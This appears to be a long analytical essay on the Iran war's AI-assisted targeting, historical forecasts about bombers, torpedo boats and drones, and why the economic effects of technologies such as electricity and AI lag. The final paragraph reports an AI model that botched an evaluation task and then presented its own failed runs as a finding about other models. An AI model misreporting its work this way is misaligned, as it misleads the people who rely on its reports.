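The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose and coordinate targets. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, much of the work on lists of proposed targets took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

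One of the first day's targets was a school in the southern town of Minab. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land once part of a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

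The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with commercial images that show a school more than seven years before the attack. Either the officials' images were older than reported or nobody recognised the school in them.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry blame several things. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to check targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one of the ten people at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that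 it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, and said that the American failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. By late September the Pentagon had not released its report, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Accounts of what Maven did therefore come mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software or staff cuts.

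The known facts still fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument well. Maven reduced the work needed to prepare targets, which increased the need for accurate data and people to check it, while the Pentagon was cutting the staff who did some of that checking. Preparing targets faster also produces more errors unless accuracy improves. If 1% of targets are mistakes, going from 100 targets to 1,000 raises the number of mistakes from one to ten. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. However, a review might not have saved the school, and the incorrect database entry could have misled a slower process too.

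Some of the missing checks may not need humans. After the attack, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. If such tools prove reliable, AI would itself supply one of the complements it depends on. But they can only find contradictions in data they can access, and the analyst's 2019 remarks were in a separate system.

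Planners had hoped to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, but did not succeed. According to a US Army report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, Iran's retaliation in the opening hours was the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. It might have been heavier if the first strikes had been slower. American and allied forces intercepted most of it, but on 1 March an Iranian drone that no sensor had detected killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. By early December the war had killed 23 American service members and wounded 871, according to Pentagon figures in News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026).

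The Army's investigators concluded that commanders had made every effort to prevent deaths at the post. A surviving officer, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, told Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against Iranian drones. The Atlantic, cited by A News, reported that Pentagon leaders had repeatedly rejected advice from American officers to send interceptor drones to bases in the Middle East, although Ukraine had already shown that they worked against the same family of Iranian drones.

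## How opponents respond to a new weapon

The interceptor drones that American officers wanted for Kuwait were a response to a fairly new weapon. Forecasters often leave such responses out. They compare a future, better version of the weapon with today's defences and conclude that nothing will stop it. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, found this mistake in the debate about future drones. Writers assumed that drones would improve while air defences stayed the same, although advances in sensors and computing also help defenders find drones. The title alludes to Baldwin's speech about the bomber, which is the best-documented case of the same mistake.

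### Douhet and the casualty estimates

The Italian officer Giulio Douhet made the classic case for the bomber in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that an air force should first destroy enemy aircraft on the ground, then bomb cities and factories until civilians lost the will to fight. He thought defence was hopeless because aircraft were so fast and the sky so large. Classics of Strategy notes that he promised a quick and decisive end to war, which would spare armies another stalemate like that of 1914–18.

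*The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), traces British planners' estimates of air-raid casualties to German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Sixteen night raids had caused about 52 casualties per ton of bombs. In 1924 the Air Staff rounded this to 50, a third of them deaths. Officials kept multiplying by 50 as their estimates of German bomb loads rose. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from.

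The Air Staff's figure for casualties per ton of bombs was flawed. According to *The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter, the 1,088 casualties used to calculate it included 130 people hit by anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. The Air Staff had also assumed that 21 tons of bombs were dropped, while another official history gave about 24.5. Excluding those 158 people and using the higher tonnage lowers the rate to about 38 casualties per ton. Using a fixed multiplier also meant assuming that Londoners would stay where they were, although each evacuation would reduce the number of people exposed to later bombs.

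In 1938 the Home Office adopted an even higher figure, 72 casualties per ton of bombs, based on a few raids on Barcelona. About six months later it received data for almost all of the Spanish Civil War, which gave 17 per ton. Titmuss could not tell whether anyone had paid attention to the new data.

In 1937 the planners assumed that a 60-day attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. A committee of psychiatrists warned the following year that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. At 50 casualties per ton, the planners' total implies about 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, according to provisional figures in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history. German attacks killed 62,464 civilians in Great Britain, so about twice the expected weight of bombs killed roughly a tenth as many people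 as expected.

Raids on large British cities in 1940 and 1941 caused 15 to 20 casualties per ton of bombs. Titmuss attributes the gap between this rate and the forecast partly to bad evidence and partly to what the British did to protect themselves. In the London region in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in areas with more than 40 people per acre, but only 2.9 in areas with fewer than five. Moving people even a few miles out of the centre therefore saved lives. Shelters also helped, although nobody can say exactly how much of the gap they explain.

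The planners had also prepared for the wrong problems, mass burials and panic, and given little thought to people who would lose their homes. The bombing drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed, and it had made some 2.25 million people homeless by June 1941.

### Radar, fighters and attrition

Baldwin's argument rested on the difficulty of finding a bomber in 100 cubic miles of cloud. Radar, which locates aircraft by their radio echoes, largely solved that problem. British scientists detected a bomber this way in February 1935, less than three years after his speech. By 1940 Britain had connected its early warning system to a control network that directed fighters towards the attackers. Military History Matters' *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet* describes how heavy losses forced the Germans to switch to night raids. Bombers then got through, but they did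 not break London's infrastructure or morale.

Even a bomber force that gets through on every raid can lose a campaign. If defenders shoot down 5% of the bombers each time, only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the original crews are left after 30 missions, the usual tour for a British bomber crew. At that loss rate, an air force that sends 1,000 bombers on ten raids a month would need 500 new aircraft and crews every month to keep up its strength.

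Small changes in a bomber force's loss rate greatly change how many bombs it can deliver. John Alexander writes in a Royal Air Force review of *How the War Was Won* that the rate for Allied bombers fell to 1.4% per sortie in 1944. At that rate, about 66% of crews survive 30 sorties, and the average bomber flies about 71 before it is lost. At a 5% loss rate it flies 20, so the lower rate lets the same factory output deliver more than three times as many bombs.

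American commanders believed that heavily armed bombers flying in formation could defend themselves. They tested this at Schweinfurt, where factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) reports that 36 of 200 bombers failed to return on 17 August 1943, and 62 of 228 on 14 October. At the October rate, about 4% of crews would have survived ten missions. Both raids severely damaged the target, but the Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany without fighter escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

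### Repair and dispersal

In those four months, a German official with unlimited priority for labour and materials spread production among smaller sites, engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on their stocks. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. Bearing production at Schweinfurt had fallen to 35% of its earlier level after the first raid, yet the Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

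Aircraft factories recovered in the same way. In one week of February 1944 the Allies dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on them, but in March the German air force accepted more planes than it had in January. It accepted 39,807 in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. German industry had been working well below capacity, often on a single shift, so it had spare labour and machines for repairs.

Douhet was partly right about morale. The survey's interviewers found that Germans under bombing lost faith in their leaders and in victory, and would have voted to end the war if they could. But they lived in a police state and mostly kept working. Bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany over the whole war, about half the number British planners had feared would die in Britain in two months, and it did not make the German government surrender.

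### How air power became decisive after all

Rising output doesn't prove that the bombing failed, because output might have risen faster without it. The attackers also adapted. In December 1943 the Americans received the P-51 Mustang, a fighter with enough range to escort bombers deep into Germany. Commanders soon told escort pilots to hunt German fighters instead of mainly guarding the bombers. Germany could replace the aircraft it lost but not the experienced pilots. By the invasion of Normandy in June 1944, its air force had only 80 operational planes in France to oppose the landings.

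Because the Allies controlled the air, they could overcome German repairs by bombing the same targets repeatedly. The largest synthetic oil plant, at Leuna, was partly working again about ten days after the first attack in May 1944. Allied bombers returned 21 times, and over the following year the plant averaged 9% of its capacity. Monthly output from all of Germany's synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 in September. The German air force had to cut pilot training to save fuel, which weakened the defence further. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks had no petrol and the Soviet army overran them.

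Attacks on railways and canals did even more damage. Weekly loadings of German freight cars fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, so factories could not get coal or ship their products. The survey concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. However, the Allies had always planned to win by invading, and the fall in rail traffic came more than four years after British bombing began. Douhet had expected bombing to win quickly by making civilians despair, but it contributed most when it deprived armies of fuel and transport.

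The historian Phillips O'Brien gives air power a larger role. In the *Introduction* to *How the War Was Won* (2015), he says the war had no decisive battles. He argues that Allied air and sea power destroyed over half of German and Japanese equipment before it reached a battlefield. In the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII* (2015), he says that by 1944 a quarter of the aircraft Germany and Japan built were lost outside combat, through poor pilot training, fuel shortages or bad workmanship. By contrast, Alexander reports that the armoured vehicles Germany lost at Kursk, the largest tank battle of the war, were worth less than 1% of its weapons production that year.

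O'Brien's account may also help explain what happened to the thousands of German fighters that the survey could not trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2024) summarises his evidence that dispersed and underground factories were far from suppliers and railways, and that their aircraft often broke down on the way to the front. Dispersal kept production figures high while reducing the number of planes that could fight. Defence also took up much of Germany's weapons production, 60% of which eventually went to aircraft and anti-aircraft munitions.

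Alexander finds the argument persuasive but one-sided. He thinks O'Brien underplays Germany's enormous losses of soldiers on the Eastern Front, which shares of weapons production don't measure. He also points out that American B-29s could reach Japan only after the United States captured the Mariana Islands.

### The torpedo boat

In the 1880s the French naval thinkers of the Jeune École, or "Young School", expected small, cheap torpedo boats to make armoured battleships obsolete. Russian launches had attacked Turkish ships with torpedoes in the war of 1877–78. The school's founder, Admiral Théophile Aube, became navy minister in 1886. The idea suited France, which could not afford to match the British fleet. The Naval Review's *What does the French 'Jeune Ecole' theory teach us* adds that journalists, newly protected by the press law of 1881, promoted the idea heavily and members of parliament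 embraced simplistic versions of it. According to a prize essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1892, many people had believed that large ships would "go down at once" before the torpedo boat.

Navies responded to torpedo boats by fitting battleships with searchlights, nets and quick-firing guns that could hit a small boat before it came within torpedo range. In the 1890s Britain built torpedo-boat destroyers, larger and faster ships that hunted torpedo boats and carried torpedoes themselves. Battleships remained the core of every major fleet for another half-century, although they now needed escorts.

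The Jeune École had also wanted to attack merchant shipping, and German submarines did so with great success in both world wars until defenders adapted. In May 1943, convoy escorts and aircraft with better sensors and weapons helped sink 41 submarines, a fifth of Germany's operational fleet.

### Drones in Ukraine

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) uses the conflicts in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test whether drones have revolutionised war, as many observers concluded from Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020. It describes air warfare since the 1960s as a competition between hiding and finding, in which aircraft that cannot avoid detection are quickly lost. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, the study found that drones succeeded when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker opponents, and achieved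 less once those opponents had advanced air defences.

In their other article, Calcara and colleagues argue that radar can detect small, slow, low-flying drones, which many writers had assumed would escape it. They say that small size shortens detection range only a little, that operators can change the filters that make radars ignore slow objects, and that a radar on a mast or an aircraft can detect much lower targets. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Lawfare estimated that Russian defences had a 90% chance of shooting down a Gray Eagle, a large American drone.

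Both articles, however, cover only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off. They exclude small drones on the expectation that these would matter only in local fighting, but small drones came to dominate the front in Ukraine. Fried, in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, estimates that about 10,000 drones are used a day and calls the change a revolution in tactics.

*Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Biddle, 2023) argues that the war showed evolution, with armies updating their equipment and methods as they always have. According to the Saltzman Institute's summary of Biddle's argument, both sides adapted in ways that greatly reduced the net effect of new equipment, and the results looked more like those of the world wars. Some analysts blamed drones for the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. CNAS (2023), a Washington research group, also pointed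 to layered Russian defences, badly coordinated Ukrainian attacks and late deliveries of Western weapons.

Russia and Ukraine kept adapting to each other's drones after Biddle wrote. CNAS (2024) found that electronic warfare, such as jamming a drone's radio link, was the most effective defence. Soldiers also tried wire nets, used drones to attack other drones and tracked down the operators. By 2025 both armies were flying drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect, and Ukraine was using cheap interceptor drones against long-range attack drones.

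Heavy losses limit attack drones less than they limited bombers, because an attack drone is not meant to come back. If defences stop nine in ten of 10,000 drones a day, 1,000 still get through. That is enough to make driving or gathering near the front extremely dangerous, and Biddle's 2023 article cannot settle what effect drones have in such numbers. Even so, neither army won a decisive victory with them in 2025. Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who considers drones strategically irrelevant in Ukraine because they cannot take or hold ground. That goes too far, since drones that stop an attack help soldiers hold their positions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Hype and Airpower Amnesia* is closer to the evidence in arguing that small drones are reshaping ground combat more than air warfare. They have changed how both armies fight without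 giving either a lasting advantage.

### When a response comes too late

A response can help only if it arrives before the contest is over:

warning before the fighting + length of the fighting > time to devise, produce and learn to use the defence

If a defence takes three years to prepare and the enemy learns of the weapon one year before a war, the war has to last more than two years for the defence to matter. Britain had nearly eight years between Baldwin's speech and the German raids of 1940.

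Secrecy shortens the warning a defender gets, sometimes to nothing. Japan had three days between the first atomic bomb and the second. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones near air bases deep inside Russia after smuggling them in by lorry, so the drones did not have to fly across the defended border. But a weapon is hard to keep secret once someone has used it, and an attacker who plans to repeat Ukraine's method has to expect guards to search lorries.

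An attacker can also surprise an opponent with familiar weapons. Everyone knew in 1941 that Japan had aircraft carriers, yet Japan lost only 29 pilots in its attack on Pearl Harbor. Two days later its planes sank two large British warships, and it lost four bombers. Japanese planners expected the United States to need 18 months to two years to go on the offensive, and then to accept a compromise peace. Instead, the United States kept fighting, which gave it time to build the carriers and aircraft and train the crews it had lacked.

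A short war leaves the defender little time for this kind of recovery. France fell in six weeks in 1940, too quickly to regroup its tanks. Hitler then expected to defeat the Soviet Union in four months, and in September 1941 he was so confident that he ordered large cuts in war production. The Soviet Union survived, and German industry spent much of the war making up for the mistake. A forecaster who assumes that a weapon will end a war before anyone can counter it has assumed that the weapon is decisive, which is what the forecast is supposed to establish.

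Sometimes the right defence arrives too late or in too small a number. Germany had built 1,400 jet aircraft by May 1945. The Strategic Bombing Survey judged that these jets would have sharply increased Allied bomber losses if they had been available six months earlier with good pilots, though they might not have changed the outcome. Germany also produced nearly 200 submarines designed to stay underwater and escape radar, but only eight became operational.

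A defender may never have enough of a defence that costs far more than the attack. CNAS reports that Russia used cheap attack drones partly to make Ukraine use up its scarce interceptor missiles. If each drone cost $50,000 and each interceptor missile $1 million, a hundred drones would cost $5 million, and stopping them with one missile each would cost $100 million. The defender might still pay that if every drone would otherwise destroy something worth more than $1 million, but could not keep doing so against an attacker with a similar budget. Interceptor drones that cost $5,000 each and worked half the time would stop the same hundred drones for about $1 million.

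## Why economic effects lag behind inventions

The economic effects of a civilian technology can take decades to appear, even though no enemy is trying to defeat it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity is output relative to inputs such as hours of work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David answered that electricity had also looked disappointing in 1900, about 20 years after the first power stations opened.

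### The dynamo

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

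American factories probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Printers and clothing makers liked motors because they were clean and ran at a steady speed, but steam remained cheaper for most large factories.

In the 1890s engineers began to recommend group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. A factory could then run a few machines without turning every shaft in the building. Owners could also add the motors to their existing plant, which helps explain why group drive stayed popular until the 1920s.

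The largest gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and made the overhead shafts unnecessary. Builders could then build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work required and alter one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, stress that these advantages went well beyond saving energy.

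| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the 20 years to 1919, while motors were taking over half of all factory drive. It rose by 72% in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, then rose by half.

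Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electricity. Suppose that running an old steam plant costs $100 for each batch of goods, and that a new electric plant would cost $80 to run and $30 to pay for. The owner should keep the old plant, because the new one would cost $110 in total. Someone without a factory would have to pay for a building either way, so they should choose electricity. Power was also expensive until regional utilities cut their prices between 1914 and 1917.

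David and Wright nevertheless reject a purely technological explanation of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year immigrated to the United States, but the war and then new laws cut the numbers sharply. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, kept workers longer and had more reason to use their time well. Electricity still seems to have mattered a great deal, because productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, and those that electrified most tended to get the largest increases in output per unit of capital. But if the surge also needed a change in immigration, its timing is weak evidence of how long another technology will take to raise productivity.

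Critics objected that computers had little in common with electric motors. David defended the comparison in *Understanding digital technology's evolution*, arguing that such a transition should produce mismeasured output, disappointed expectations and a long period of learning, all at the same time. American productivity growth did pick up around 1995, five years after his original article, but the surge faded within about a decade.

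### What railways added

Forecasters can also overestimate a technology by comparing it with nothing instead of with the next best alternative. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel asked what it would have cost the United States in 1890 to move the same goods by river, canal and wagon. He called the extra cost the social saving of the railways:

social saving = cost of moving the goods without railways − actual cost with them

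Boats were often cheaper per mile than trains, but they were slow and the canals froze in winter, so Fogel added the cost of keeping larger stocks of goods. Hauling goods to the water by wagon cost more than ten times as much per mile as rail. He still estimated the social saving from railroads on farm products at less than 3% of national output, assuming that without them the country would have built some 5,000 more miles of canals and improved its roads. For all freight, he thought the saving was below 5%, or little more than a year's economic growth at the time.

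Some critics doubted that canals could have carried so much extra traffic at the same price. Paul David objected in 1969 that Fogel had left out economies of scale, such as the larger factories that a national market makes possible. Fogel could answer that he had also exaggerated the saving in one respect, because people would have shipped less if transport had cost more.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) tested Fogel's result with county-level data. They estimated that removing the railways would have cut the value of American farmland by about 60%, and that new canals would have prevented only a small part of the loss. Even so, the annual loss came to a little over 3% of national output, close to Fogel's figure. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later found a much larger loss when they studied manufacturing and allowed for workers and capital not being where they were most productive.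 Fogel's calculation is convincing for the cost of moving wheat, but much less so for everything else that people did differently because they had railways.

### Investment that the statistics miss

Redesigning a factory takes managers' time and workers' training, and official statistics mostly don't count either as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this omission at first makes a general-purpose technology look less productive than it is, and later makes it look more productive than it is.

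Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year working out how to use a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has also produced something useful. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity then jumps by 28%, although the firm makes only 15% more than at the start. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

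Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and equipment, the difference may represent skills, software and ways of working. When they included the hidden investment connected with computers, their estimate of American productivity in 2017 was about 16% above the official level.

However, share prices can also be high because investors are too optimistic, and the method cannot easily distinguish optimism from real but invisible assets. A useless technology would also cause a dip in productivity. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence for the J-curve: American manufacturers that adopted AI before chatbots arrived tended to lose productivity at first, especially older firms. Anyone using the J-curve to forecast still has to show that the time and money are going into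 skills and methods that will raise productivity later.

### The slowest step

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the gain. For a share *s* of the work made *k* times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the total time because the other parts take as long as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a ten-month project consists of eight months of work that AI can do and two months of waiting for official approval, an AI that works ten times as fast cuts the eight months to 0.8. The project then takes 2.8 months, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only cut it to two months, or five times the original speed.

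| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Made 2 times faster | Made 10 times faster | Made 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI is ten times as fast as people, making it faster achieves little unless it can also do more of the job. If AI does 80% of the work, going from 10 times to 100 times human speed raises the speed-up of the whole job from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. If it stays at 10 times human speed but does 95% of the work, the whole job speeds up 6.9 times.

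The formula gives how long one project takes, not how many projects a company can run. If waiting for approval takes up none of its staff's time, the company can start many more projects while it waits, and its output could rise nearly tenfold. Once the officials who grant approval became overloaded, they would be the new bottleneck.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied similar reasoning to a whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of only about 0.7% over the decade. The multiplication is sound, but he took the share of tasks from studies of much weaker systems. If AI cut costs by 30% on 40% of tasks, the same method would give 12%.

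### Leading in use instead of invention

If the gains depend on skills and reorganisation, the country that invents a technology may not benefit most from it. Jeffrey Ding makes this case for national economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he argues against the theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and keeping their profits. He and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion about electricity in armed forces.

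Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, and to the large number of mechanical engineers the country trained. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. But American firms outside the computer industry used computers more widely than Japanese firms did, and Japan fell behind.

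A historian could object that these countries differed in too many other ways. The United States had far more land and people than Germany. Japan's property and stock markets collapsed in the early 1990s, which would have slowed its economy however many computers its firms used. Diffusion also requires access to the technology. Any country could buy machine tools in 1890, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so a country that leads in invention may be able to slow diffusion in a rival country.

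### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Very fast invention does not necessarily speed up the other two. They expect diffusion to take decades, as it did for electricity.

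"AI as Normal Technology" takes its evidence mainly from uses in which mistakes can do serious harm. A review of about 50 applications of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to keep every round of practice on real roads safe.

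In *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the ability to solve specified tasks, from power, the ability to change the world. Power depends on what people allow a system to do. For example, an AI might know as much as any medical researcher, but it can't do the job unless people let it run trials on patients. They conclude that no laboratory test can show that AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because that depends on the economy as well as the AI.

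Narayanan and Kapoor use the same distinction to reject comparisons between AGI and the atomic bomb. The first bomb had clearly worked, and it affected the war within weeks. They argue that AGI's arrival would be neither as clear nor as quick to have effects. Experts already disagreed in 2025 about whether OpenAI's model o3 qualified as AGI, and a company's announcement of AGI would not by itself change how any other firm worked. Narayanan and Kapoor may even overstate how decisive the bomb was, since the American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade.

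Narayanan and Kapoor's account of power is less convincing when people are competing. Firms and armies can choose to keep a human in charge of every important step, but they may then lose to a rival that doesn't. Before the attack on Iran, the Pentagon cut the staff who checked targets while adopting software that produced targets faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives and regulation to favour careful oversight, which is plausible for hospitals and airlines but much less so for an army that wants to act quickly. They also accept that they could be wrong about AI improving itself, and that some of its effects might then be sudden.

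### AI that installs itself

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that the two looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. The group is also behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can simply ask a chatbot about a treatment plan. The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

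It attributes this speed to how easily a general system that understands ordinary language can fit into an office, much as a new assistant would. A sufficiently capable AI might also rewrite a firm's software, train its staff and reorganise its work, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. In the formula, such an AI would raise *s* as well as *k*.

The AI Futures Project is also less interested in the average firm than in AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects AI companies to adopt new systems almost immediately and use them to speed up AI research. The resulting superintelligence could help remove other bottlenecks, including by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group grants that building robots or refitting factories faces more barriers, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

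The boldest users of AI set the pace of economic change where they can finish a job alone or take customers from slower competitors. New firms may be especially important because they can organise everything around AI from the start, just as someone building a new factory in the 1920s could design it for electric motors without having to protect an investment in line shafts. But many jobs depend on other people, and the slowest participant can then set the pace. For example, a lawyer who drafts a claim in ten minutes still has to wait for the same court.

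The survey figures also count everyone who uses AI, however little they use it. A study cited in *AI as Normal Technology* found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. If each hour of use saved about 15 minutes, labour productivity rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.9%. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of importance, since an official could get advice on a country's whole tariff policy in one session. That is a fair point about influence, but an increase in economic output large enough to transform a country should eventually appear in hours or productivity.

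### Adoption and time saved

Use of AI at work has since grown quickly. Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI in 11 euro area countries rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of factory drive, though that is a stricter measure than a count of users.

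Price is less of an obstacle than it was for electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. At that rate, work that cost $1,000 one year would cost $77 the next and about $6 the year after.

The median European AI user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it, so the saving across the whole workforce was about 3.8% of hours. That is at least four times the American estimate for 2024, although the countries and methods differ. Workers who wrote or corrected code with AI saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers used it for that. Economists at the European Central Bank caution that saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce more.

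Relying on people's own estimates of the time AI saves them is risky. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random when they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

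METR updated its earlier finding in February 2026 after a larger experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. The experiment had also become hard to run because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where AI helped most. METR thought the true gain was likely larger than its estimate.

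Studies of simpler work found clear benefits earlier. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. Less experienced agents gained most. The increase is real and large enough that it could matter if it spread, but it was for one task, where the company could easily measure success and already had software to add the assistant to.

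### Whole jobs

Tests of whole projects measure what employers need more closely than tests of single steps do. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges count AI work as a success only if it is at least as good as a paid professional's. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, though AI still failed about five projects in six.

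Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October 2026 round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models.

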